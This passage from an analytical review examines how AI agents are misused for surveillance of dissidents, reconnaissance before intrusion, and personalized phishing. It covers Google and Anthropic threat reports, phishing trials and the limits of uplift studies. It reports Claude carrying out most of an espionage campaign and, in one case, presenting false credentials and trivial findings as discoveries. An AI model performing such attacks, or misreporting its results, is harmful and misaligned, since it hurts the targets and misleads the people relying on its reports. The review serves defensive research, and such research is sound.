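Both companies' reports describe operations targeting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li," whose X account publishes protest footage and censored news. The law enforcement user described harassing the account, and the cyber police in Anthropic's report were monitoring it. The users in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for insults to post at his account, but the model declined to write personal attacks. The reports suggest that prominent critics attract several operations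 at once, though they don't show that the groups worked together.

Anthropic also reports that the operator who was recruiting people in Syria planned to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad through automated accounts and mass complaints to social networks. The company describes the planning but not an attack.

Almost everyone in these cases worked for a government, a contractor or an organized political group, and none was a private person stalking someone they knew. This doesn't show that such stalking is rare, because one man who looks up a former partner leaves far less for investigators to notice than a bureau that files daily reports, and his questions may look like anyone else's. Providers also miss people who gather on fringe forums and use other companies' models. Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* advises security teams to monitor fringe platforms because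 threats originate there. The company has an interest in that advice because it sells monitoring tools, but a provider's logs can't replace monitoring the places where harassers talk to one another.

### The Citizen Lab researchers' reading

Three researchers at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital threats to civil society, examined Anthropic's cases in October 2026. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, call on AI companies to help curb repressive governments that reach across borders. The anoni.net community summarizes their argument in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). The researchers see four changes:

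- Repression costs less, because AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers it used to require.
- Governments can turn the public traces of exile communities into reports on people's contacts, politics, locations and weaknesses.
- A few employees can supervise monitoring that runs largely by itself.
- The results can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants.

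The cases support the second and third changes most directly, because Anthropic saw the reports and the automated systems. The first change is plausible, but no case includes a budget. The closest to a before-and-after comparison is Anthropic's statement that the religious-affairs unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, and the company doesn't explain how it knows this. Evidence for the fourth change comes mainly from the recruitment in Syria and the questions about venues. The researchers note that Anthropic's report doesn't show that this reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

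In the researchers' earlier interviews, people who had faced digital threats from governments described fear and isolation, and some had censored themselves or given up activism. A government might therefore consider surveillance successful even if it never sends anyone to a march. The interviews concern digital repression in general, so they can't show how much harm AI added.

All the cases in the commentary come from Anthropic's report, so the commentary gives a second interpretation of them but doesn't independently confirm them. The researchers point out that one company could see only part of the activity, over a short period, and that some of its attributions are uncertain. They still value the report because earlier warnings about AI and repression abroad relied mostly on what the technology could do, with few actual cases.

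Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, also thinks AI has made state surveillance cheaper. But TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that he thinks it has not changed whom governments target. That seems to count against the cost argument, under which people once too unimportant to investigate will become targets.

The two are easier to reconcile if Klein means communities rather than individuals. Anthropic writes that nearly all the surveillance operations went after the same exile and dissident groups that these governments have long pursued. A government could keep the same list of enemies and still open files on many more of their students, teachers and relatives. The private citizens in the religious-affairs dossiers fit that pattern but don't prove it. Checking whether they are new targets would require comparing the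 dossiers with the unit's files from before it used AI, which Anthropic doesn't have.

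## Documented use for reconnaissance before intrusion and fraud

In the surveillance cases, a file on someone was the finished product for the police units and contractors, but hackers and fraudsters use a file only to reach something else, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a bank account. After this reconnaissance, they still have to get in, find what is valuable, take it before anyone stops them and turn it into intelligence or money.

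Attackers research both people and systems. They try to find out who works for an organization, what those people do, how to reach them and what they would find believable. This research usually leads to phishing, in which a deceptive message gets someone to give up a password or open a harmful link. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient. Attackers also try to find out which of an organization's computers can be reached from the internet, what software they run and whether it has known flaws.

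An attacker who wants a hospital's payroll records might learn that the payroll manager spoke at a conference last month and send her a fake message from the organizers. Or he might find a server that the hospital never updated, in which case he doesn't need to research the staff. Programs were scanning the internet for exposed servers long before language models, but a person had to read the conference schedule and think of a pretext. Research agents therefore change research on people more than they change the search for exposed servers.

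### What Google saw

Google regularly reports on how hackers use AI, including its own model, Gemini. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* has the best evidence of hackers using AI to research people, because Google could sometimes compare what a group asked Gemini with what the group did next.

| Group and its link to a state | What it researched with Gemini | What Google saw next |
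|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 (none established) | Email addresses and account credentials | Phishing aimed at all the same accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector |
| Temp.HEX (China) | Individuals, including some in Pakistan, and separatist organizations | No direct attack resulting from the research, but similar targets in Pakistan soon appeared in the group's campaign |
| APT42 (Iran) | Official email addresses and possible business partners; a believable persona based on a target's biography | No specific attack reported |
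| UNC2970 (North Korea) | Defense and cybersecurity companies, including technical jobs and salaries | No specific attack reported |

Only UNC6418 clearly researched particular accounts and then attacked them, and Google doesn't report whether the messages deceived anyone. UNC2970 already posed as corporate recruiters, so the salary research probably helped it with a method it was already using. Google acknowledges that a real recruiter might ask the same questions.

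Google thinks models let these groups move from research to attack faster and against more people, but it gives no measurements. It had not yet seen any state-backed group gain a breakthrough capability. This matches OpenAI's view from four months earlier that attackers were adding AI to old methods.

Some of the questions reported in the May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) were more precise than earlier ones. Users asked models who reported to whom in the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies, and which outside firms those companies dealt with. Such details help an attacker write to the few employees who can approve a payment or open other people's accounts. One user asked for the exact model of computer that a high-value target owned and for photographs of the person using it. Google doesn't say whether the AI model found any photographs.

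The same report describes a suspected Chinese group that used agents to examine the systems of a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents kept a running record of their findings and used it to choose their next step, much as a research agent does with web pages. Google doesn't report a break-in at either company.

Google's September findings on research into people were similar. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that another Chinese group was profiling high-value targets and that APT42 was still looking up email addresses and translating its lures.

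In November, Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The attackers' agents studied newly released security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked websites that might still have those flaws. Victim data pointed to French sites in media, entertainment and education.

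This kind of attack doesn't require learning who works at the victim's office. Google said that the break-ins still relied on stolen passwords and outdated software, but that their speed and scale were new (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The automated tools also left a lot of evidence, which makes them easier to catch for now.

### Espionage campaigns on Claude

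Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian espionage operation that the company calls GTG-20006. The operators used Claude to gather information from public sources, build lists of people to phish, and identify the email and remote-access systems that their targets ran. Anthropic considers the operation's targets and methods typical of Russian state espionage, and its attribution is consistent with public reports tying the operators to the hacking group known as Midnight Blizzard.

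The operators' plans, research and live attacks covered more than 20 organizations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators took mail from at least eight organizations, among them a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa.

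Anthropic's published account doesn't show how much of this began with the target lists. It doesn't say how many people were on them or how many responded. Claude also helped at every later stage, from running the phishing to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The theft in North Africa started differently, with stolen credentials for a remote-access system.

Some of the operation's most useful information about people was not public. The operators broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, then combined guest records with data from guests' devices to identify Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. An agent that reads only the open web would have been very unlikely to learn who was staying in which hotel.

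In an earlier campaign, the attackers researched only systems, as far as Anthropic has described it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account that November.

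People chose the targets. Claude then examined the targets' systems with almost no guidance. It worked on several organizations at once and kept separate notes on each. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours on research and the break-in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

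Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. The group could evidently research far more organizations than it could enter, so reconnaissance did not limit the number of break-ins. Claude also slowed the group by reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. This was a 2025 model, and later ones may need less checking.

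GTG-10007, another Chinese-speaking group from the September 2026 report, did a lot of research, but it led to fewer attacks than one might expect. Two of the group's members were undergraduates. The group ran 13 agents on a schedule to download public material, such as US military contract notices and posts by social media personas, and other software summarized and scored it. Its agents also examined the networks of governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia.

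The group targeted about 50 organizations, many of them outside China, and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from one Southeast Asian agency. But when its members took part in break-ins themselves, they worked only against victims inside China. Anthropic doesn't explain why.

### The 832 banned accounts

Case studies tend to cover dramatic incidents, so the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, all banned over one year, are a useful check. The team compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog that sorts attackers' techniques into 14 broad tactics, the first of which is reconnaissance.

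The accounts used Claude for all 14 tactics, but most often for help developing tools, mostly malicious software (about 69% of accounts). The next most common techniques were disguising files (65%), collecting data from local systems (56%) and weakening a victim's defenses (55%). No single reconnaissance technique could therefore have appeared in more than 55% of the accounts.

The data probably understates how many of these people researched their targets. Anthropic could include an account only if it had enough detail about the malicious activity, and a request for a company's organization chart gives an investigator little evidence of that. An attacker can also do the research with an ordinary search engine and use Claude only for the programming.

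Over the year, the accounts' use of Claude shifted toward later stages of an attack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that help with phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year, while help with listing the user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%. Listing user accounts is also research, but an intruder can do it only after getting into the network.

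Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Security analysts more often multiply such components, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim could score zero. Adding them gives that person a score above zero, but the score measures how worried a defender should be rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

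The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from computer to computer inside a network averaged 56.4, and this technique predicted a high score better than any other. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues think better detection may explain part of the rise.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues conclude that the difference between low and high risk is now orchestration, meaning how well someone has set up a model to link the stages of an attack and carry them out by itself.

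They have better evidence about skill than about orchestration. The ATT&CK catalog has no entry for orchestration, so they couldn't count it across the 832 accounts as they did everything else. Their evidence for it comes mainly from the Chinese campaign of 2025, which scored 100 despite using an ordinary number of techniques. Orchestration is a convincing explanation of that case, and Google's November findings fit it, but nobody has yet tested the explanation on a large set of attackers.

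### Trials of personalized phishing

A trial can, in principle, show whether a message works better because an agent researched the recipient, which threat reports can't. The best-known trial, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), used models that are long out of date.

The team recruited 101 people around universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants stated their affiliation and field and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked a link.

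| Group | How the email came about | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted from ordinary spam; mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group, offering a research collaboration | 54% |
| AI | An agent profiled each person; a model wrote each email | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with a person able to step in | 56% |

The agent's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of participants and inaccurate for 4%. The agent usually needed only two to five sources. The sign-up form made the search easier by providing each participant's affiliation and field, which let the agent find the right person even when the name was common. The models never refused to do the research.

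The trial, often cited as proof that AI matches human experts at spear phishing, compared two different tasks. The agent looked up each recipient's projects, interests and colleagues, while the experts wrote a single email that would suit any student or researcher. The click rates matched, so the extra detail brought no measurable gain over knowing that the recipients worked or studied at a university.

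The groups were so small that a real gain could have gone unnoticed. With about 25 people in a group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 35% to 72%. The control email was adapted spam, whereas the emails from the experts and the models followed established advice on persuasion, so better writing rather than research may account for much of the jump from 12% to 54%.

The agent's advantage is scale. One email can suit 25 academics, but nurses, builders and accountants each need a different approach, which an agent can supply cheaply. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), cites an earlier simulation in which phishing paid so poorly that only people with a strong taste for risk would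 attempt it. If that is right, cheaper research and writing could attract new fraudsters as well as help existing ones.

The results of phishing trials differ. In several trials from the year before, AI-written emails needed a person's help to match those of experts. Heiding and colleagues attribute the difference to better models, which is plausible, although the trials also had different participants and emails.

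In a later trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested personalized emails on 7,700 participants, about 76 times as many as Heiding and colleagues. A trial of this size can detect much smaller effects. The researchers also started with less information, using participants' email addresses to search for personal details. This is closer to the position of a fraudster with a leaked mailing list, who has no sign-up form listing where everyone works. Because of these differences, comparing the two trials' click rates isn't enough to show whether models have become more persuasive.

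Fraud also requires more than a click. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, the link led to a survey, and a real victim would still have had to enter a password or approve a payment. Filters also stop many phishing emails before they reach anyone. The same team found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which no office would accept.

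### How much of the harm comes from reconnaissance

The value of researching people depends on whether an attacker needs a particular person or will settle for anyone. Take the control email, which 12% of recipients clicked. If an intruder sends it to 25 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is

1 − 0.88²⁵ ≈ 96%

An attacker who needs only one way into a company gains almost nothing from careful profiles of 25 employees, provided a crude email gets past the filters and nobody raises the alarm. If the attacker needs to deceive the payroll manager in particular, a crude email has a 12% chance of working and a better one perhaps 54%. Research on people should matter most in espionage against named officials and in fraud against employees who control money. Google saw attackers looking up these people in May.

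Few of the published cases trace a theft back to that sort of research. UNC6418 phished the accounts it had researched, but the results are unknown. GTG-20006 built target lists and stole a great deal, but the lists were one of several ways it reached its victims. In the 2025 Chinese campaign and the automated attack on French websites, the attackers needed to research systems, but their success then depended on breaking in.

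Data thieves mostly skipped the research on individuals. Anthropic disrupted several groups that it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Most of their break-ins began with stolen or exposed credentials. One member downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and used software to search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. He was looking for any company that had made this mistake, and learned which companies he had gained access to only afterward. Another affiliate broke into one software supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers without having to research each of them.

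The steps after reconnaissance also largely determine how bad an attack is. Anthropic writes that several of the most serious break-ins in its September report came from operations that a person directed at every step. Some of the fastest went from first access to large-scale theft in a few hours, so any time the attackers had saved on research made little difference to the victim.

In some cases the intrusion comes first and supplies the material for profiles. A lone French-speaking activist gained access to at least 14 organizations. Most of his targets were connected with European politics. He combined the stolen data with tens of millions of leaked records, including national health identifiers, and published a service where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Claude helped him build the software. The harm came from records that had never been public,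 so hiding people's social media posts from agents would have done little to prevent it.

Fraudsters can buy similar material. The man who searched the phone apps also ran a shop that sold stolen payment cards with their owners' personal details and a map of their addresses. His platform held about 400,000 records from a telecom company, including bank account numbers. For a thief impersonating a bank, such a record is more useful than anything an agent is likely to find in a person's old forum posts.

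None of these cases shows a fraudster using an agent to research ordinary people one at a time, although the cost argument implies that fraudsters would. Anthropic thinks the economics now favor such research, but its report also covers a network of fake dating apps, where victims come to the criminals and describe themselves. Researching victims in advance would add little to that kind of fraud. It would help more in frauds that depend on knowing something about a stranger before the first message, and victims of those frauds would have no easy way to tell that an agent had done the research.

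## What uplift studies can and cannot show

Neither an agent's test score nor a case of misuse is enough to measure uplift, which is the difference between two results:

uplift = result with the agent − result without the agent

Uplift is the difference between how well people do a task with an agent and without one. Both results have to come from the same task, done by similar people with the same time and money. Suppose 200 volunteers each try to find out where a stranger works. Half are allowed to use search engines and people-search sites, and 40% of them succeed. The other half are also allowed to use an agent, and 60% succeed, so the uplift is 20 percentage points.

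An agent could make people worse at the task, for example if they accept its wrong answers without doing their usual checks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### How a controlled trial works

The clearest examples come from research on whether AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet only or the internet plus leading language models. Everyone first had four hours of training with language models, so the result was less likely to depend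 on who already knew how to use them.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger effort. Its researchers invited more than 7,000 people, registered more than 2,000 and ended up with 527 usable "red teams," which play the attacker. The researchers tried to give three groups a similar mix of experience with language models.

Random assignment alone doesn't ensure that the control group in an uplift study works without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such studies, warns that participants in the control group can use a commercial chatbot after hours, and that search engines now have AI built in. Some developers therefore limit that group to roughly what was online in 2023.

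In uplift studies of research on people, comparing agents with a 2023 search engine would show how much AI has changed what a stalker can do. Using a current search engine as the baseline would instead show how much the stalker would lose if providers stopped agents from helping him, which is probably less.

The task also has to be hard enough for AI help to make a difference. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly managed the laboratory protocol, which left little for AI to add. The paper argues that uplift only becomes clear once researchers have described a particular actor, with motives and resources, and that they should measure success at several stages of the task. A man looking for one woman's address needs to succeed only once, however long it takes, while a fraud ring that wants thousands of victims cares about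 the cost of each. The same agent could give one of them a large uplift and the other almost none.

### What the published studies compared

Chen and colleagues came closest to a controlled trial of profiling. Their three doctoral students profiled people in their own field, so they probably knew better than most strangers where to look. But the study compared the agent with students working without it, and measuring uplift would also require people working with the agent. A student given the agent's 96 facts might have caught the seven wrong ones, or spent an hour checking awards.

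Lermen and colleagues write that their agents do in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, but they didn't time an investigator. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, also measured only what models could do. Li's six matches were to specific scientific works, and only some of them uniquely identified the interviewee, because a paper often has several authors.

Some of the main studies had people do a comparable task, some used a stand-in for human performance, and the rest tested only software.

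| Study | What the researchers compared the AI with | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, profiles | Three doctoral students | People, working without the agent |
| Mao and colleagues; Mukherjee and colleagues, street scenes | GeoGuessr players | People, working without the model |
| Heiding and colleagues, phishing | An email by human experts | People, but on a different task |
| Anthropic, photographs | GeoGuessr players' results on other images | Stand-in |
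| Anthropic, account linking | Estimated reading time | Stand-in |
| Du and colleagues, profiles | An estimated hour of human work | Stand-in |
| Ko and colleagues, film ratings | A classical matching algorithm | Software only |
| Lermen and colleagues, account matching | A classical matching algorithm | Software only |
| Wen and Li; Li, interviews | Other models, or nothing | Software only |

The phishing trial randomly assigned email recipients to groups, so it tested which message worked better, not whether the same attacker did better with AI than without.

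None of these studies gave some people an agent and withheld it from others, so none directly measured how much an agent helps. This matters most for attacks on one person, because a determined acquaintance may already have a good chance of finding the target, in which case even an excellent agent adds little.

The missing comparison matters less for attacks on thousands of people. No fraudster could afford to research 30,000 strangers by hand, so the baseline without AI is what older software could achieve. When the clues are in ordinary prose, older software achieves almost nothing, as the classical method's 0.1% on Hacker News suggests. In that case, an agent's own score is a fair estimate of its uplift, at least for the research stage.

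### Why test scores may not apply elsewhere

Most of these studies tested people who had revealed who they were, which probably inflates recall. Recall was much lower in a test of people who weren't selected this way. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find named people in a sample of search records that Google must anonymize and share with competitors under EU law. They picked 98,501 people who had attended events such as conferences and sports competitions, built profiles of them from public sources and looked for their searches. They correctly identified 0.094% of the people, or about 93, according to Google's check of the proposed matches.

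Each confirmed match took about three hours and cost €105, not counting Google's checking or the cost of running Gemini. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 67% of its Hacker News users for a few dollars each. The two results can both be right, because the Hacker News accounts held years of posts, while the search records had been anonymized to prevent such matches. The low rate may not apply to people who don't attend such events, who the team warns may be easier or harder to find.

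Invented data avoids exposing anyone, but results from it may not hold for real data. The repeated phrases in Anthropic's invented posts might make accounts easier to link, but the company designed the data so that even a perfect analyst probably couldn't link them all. It is therefore unclear whether the results overstate or understate how easily real accounts can be linked.

Wen and Li's invented interviews fooled human judges but may still contain more clues to the subject's identity than real ones. About 31% of the facts the researchers had collected about each person appeared explicitly, and another 22% were implied. If real interviewees reveal less, that could partly explain why agents named so many more subjects of the invented interviews than of the real ones. The gap could also reflect the stricter rule for counting a match in the real interviews and the choice of well-documented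 people for the invented ones.

Models may also have seen the answers in training. Anthropic tested for this directly, as did Wen and Li, but Lermen and colleagues offer only an indirect argument. They think memory can't explain everything because letting the model reason for longer raised recall on Hacker News from 36% to 45% at 99% precision. That is reasonable, though longer reasoning could also help a model confirm a name it half remembers. A remembered answer is still dangerous to the person it identifies, but it is weak evidence of the risk to someone the model has never read about.

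Other features of a test, such as Anthropic's search restrictions or the refusals of commercial models, can make a model look weaker than it is. The biology trial, by contrast, used models without their safety filters. A good report would include results with the filters on, which are more relevant to an ordinary ChatGPT user, and results with them off, which are more relevant to someone who can run an open-weight model.

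Even a correct profile is not yet a harm. d'Entremont and colleagues use a standard formula for the risk that someone identifies a person in a data set:

risk = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

Nearly all the studies of agents measure only how often a search succeeds, but a person's risk of being identified also depends on how likely someone is to search for them. If one person in 1,000 is searched for and the search works half the time, the risk is one in 2,000. Cheaper agents could raise that risk by leading more people to try, even if accuracy never improved. This calculation also leaves out what may follow identification, such as a phone call, a visit or theft.

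Chen and colleagues wrote job suggestions, product recommendations and post titles for their volunteers, some using the agent's profiles and some using no personal information. When volunteers chose the suggestions they found most appealing, 87% to 90% of their choices were based on the profiles. This is some evidence that a profile helps a stranger write something attractive, but choosing an appealing suggestion in a study is very different from sending money to a fraudster.

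### When few of the targets can be found

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision changes with the share of targets who can be found at all:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner appears in the records. For those accounts, T is how often the system names the right person and F is how often it names the wrong one. For the remaining accounts, N is how often it names anyone.

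Suppose a system with the invented rates T = 0.45, F = 0.005 and N = 0.01 is run on 10,000 accounts. These rates describe a cautious system that names somebody in only 1% of the cases where it should name nobody.

| | Half the accounts have a match | One in 100 has a match |
|---|---|---|
| Right names | 2,250 | 45 |
| Wrong names, though a match existed | 25 | 0.5 |
| Names given where no match existed | 50 | 99 |
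| Precision | 97% | 31% |

The same system now produces more wrong names than right ones, even with a 1% error rate, because there are so many more accounts that nobody can match.

Most published tests leave this problem out because every target had a match. One example is the Hacker News test on the open web, where the agent named the right person for 67% of targets and the wrong person for 7%. Nobody measured how often it would name somebody for an account whose owner had no public trace. If that rate were also 7% and only one account in ten had a findable owner, the agent's precision would drop from 90% to about 47%.

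Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often there. That may hold for a system with a carefully chosen threshold, but it is harder to assume for an agent on the open web, where far more people resemble the target than in any test collection.

The researchers studied rare matches in their Reddit test, which split each user's history in two. With a higher threshold for answering, the system could still find about 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had one. The researchers conclude that a searcher could pick out a few identifiable people among many unidentifiable ones.

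The small number of test accounts makes that result less certain than it sounds. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the system would find nine of them. At 90% precision, it could give only one wrong name in the million. But the researchers tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match. A single false match among those would imply about 200 in a million, so the published figure must come from a threshold at which they saw none.

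Seeing no wrong names in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate there would be 600 wrong names per million, and only 1.5% of the names given would be right. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare. The finding is more reliable if one account in 100 has a match, because more than half the names would then be right even at the 0.06% rate.

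### People who are wrongly identified

In the example with one match in 100, the searcher ends up with about 145 names, and about 100 of them belong to people who had nothing to do with the accounts. Precision doesn't measure how much harm these errors cause. Most people wrongly identified by a fraudster will receive an odd email, while those wrongly identified by a security service looking for an anonymous critic may be questioned or worse, along with their families.

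The people wrongly identified are unlikely to be a random selection. A system picks a wrong person because they resemble the account's owner, perhaps sharing a town, an employer and a hobby. A government that searches for a dissident from a small exile community will therefore tend to accuse someone else from that community. The accused may also struggle to prove that they didn't write something, particularly if their biography resembles the writer's.

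Common names cause a related problem. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a system that searches the news for signs that a bank's customer is involved in financial crime. The system can treat two people who share a name as one person, and the paper suggests that a date of birth or a known employer would help. A bank usually has those details and can ask the customer for more, but someone who finds an accusation on social media doesn't have them and can't ask the person accused.

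Asking a model how confident it is helps, but the same rating can correspond to different accuracy in different models. Wen and Li found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it rated its confidence "very high," but only 44% of the time when it rated it "high." For the six strongest setups, the difference in accuracy between the two ratings was 7 to 22 percentage points. A user who had learned to trust one model's "high" could therefore wrongly accuse many people after switching to another.

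Repeating a search is a weaker check on an agent's answer than it seems, because the agent can make the same mistake again. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), repeated runs on 17 cases disagreed at most twice for any model, but no participant had confirmed the identities that the models inferred.

d'Entremont and colleagues could have Google check their matches, which a real intruder could not. They warn that unverified matches can be misleading, and some of their own calculations show why. The rate they found was well below the 0.47% they had set in advance as an insignificant risk. Yet under some assumptions, such as counting every uncertain match as correct, the risk rose above the threshold.

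### What threat reports leave out

Unlike laboratory tests, threat reports describe real people with real intentions, but they lack a comparison group and a total number of cases. Ten published cases would mean about 20 surveillance operations on a provider's service if it catches half of them, but about 1,000 if it catches one in 100. Providers don't know which estimate is closer because they can't count the operations they missed.

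The cases that providers notice probably differ from those they miss, and Anthropic published only the most notable cases it found. Some of the users were also careless. Employees of Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location with foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. More discreet users would be harder to find and identify.

Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. These tips show that cooperation is useful, but they also suggest that other operations went unnoticed because nobody outside was watching them.

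A provider may not know who is using an account. The activist who built a searchable database of political opponents spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his requests appeared to come from them. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a national phone-surveillance platform. The platform then ran on local models, so Anthropic could see him writing the software but not what the intelligence service later did with it.

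Attribution may become harder as models improve. Anthropic writes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyber operation, because AI gives individuals abilities that once required a state. The same caution should apply to the Chinese weapons researcher, whose careful methods Anthropic took as a sign of state-level training, because a model can supply some of that care.

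One well-documented case in a misuse report is enough to prove that a kind of misuse happens, which no laboratory test can do. But a rise in the number of cases from one report to the next could reflect more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic lists cases and also tries to assess how much AI added to each. It defines uplift as the boost in capability from AI, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI," and looks for it in an operation's speed, scale and depth. This definition combines two different things, since an operator who writes dossiers ten times faster has gained capability but causes no more harm if nobody reads them.

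Speed is the easiest of the three to document. In one attack, intruders went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic can see that in its logs, but it has no record of how long the same people would have taken without Claude. Its statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier may well be right, but it is an expert judgment, not a measurement.

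Scale can also be measured, as long as it is clear what is being counted. If an attacker tried about 30 AI companies in four days, 30 is the number of targets, not victims. For surveillance, the number of people profiled is a better test of the cost argument than the number of reports.

Depth is the vaguest of these terms. Anthropic uses it both for how far attackers can reach into systems and for how much they know, and its definition gives no unit. For a profile, depth could mean the share of facts that no single page contains, which analysts could count using Chen and colleagues' tiers. Without such a rule, two analysts could read the same dossier and disagree about whether AI had made it deeper.

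The three measures are still useful for describing where AI helped, but they can't replace a measure of results. For influence operations, Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spread on six levels. It finds that most campaigns drew little or no genuine engagement. It applies no such scale to surveillance, where results are much harder to see. For example, a person betrayed by an informer may never learn that a model helped choose the informer.

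### A study that would settle more

Researchers could measure uplift directly by testing on consenting targets. They would recruit a few hundred people of varied ages and occupations, including some with almost no public profile and some willing to be tested on a pseudonymous account. Each would privately record the correct answers, such as their employer, town and other accounts.

A separate group of volunteers, some beginners and some trained investigators, would do the searching. The researchers would randomly assign each to ordinary search tools or to the same tools plus an agent, with equal time and training. They would record how many names each volunteer got right and wrong, and the hours and money spent. Some volunteers would also receive details an acquaintance would know, since most existing tests assume the searcher is a stranger. The researchers would watch how people used the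 agent to see whether they caught its mistakes or added their own.

The number of searches a study needs depends on the size of the effect. If ordinary tools succeed 40% of the time and the agent raises that to 60%, about 95 independent searches in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent raises it only to 45%, the study would need about 1,500 in each. A small trial that found no difference would therefore rule out a large uplift but not a modest one.

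Some of the accounts should belong to people the searchers cannot find, so that the study also measures false matches. Showing that the false-match rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such accounts with no false matches. That is too many for volunteers to search by hand, so researchers would have to measure the rate with a separate automated test on a closed collection.

The main ethical difficulty is that wrong guesses name people who never agreed to take part. An independent referee could hold the correct answers, mark each guess and delete the wrong names. The searchers could promise not to contact anyone or keep any files. Targets should see their own results first and be able to withdraw.

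In a study that an ethics board approved, Chen and colleagues showed that people will accept something close to this. Three-quarters of their volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent, and the team helped volunteers get some of the original pages taken down. A trial of uplift could offer its targets the same help. The trial would have to stop once a searcher had the right address, so researchers would still need police records and interviews with victims to learn how often people who find an address go on to use it.

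## What AI providers can prevent

A company that runs an AI model can refuse a request, investigate the account behind it, close the account and warn other companies. Its usage policy defines what it will act against. New versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies took effect in November 2026.

### The rules on profiling and surveillance

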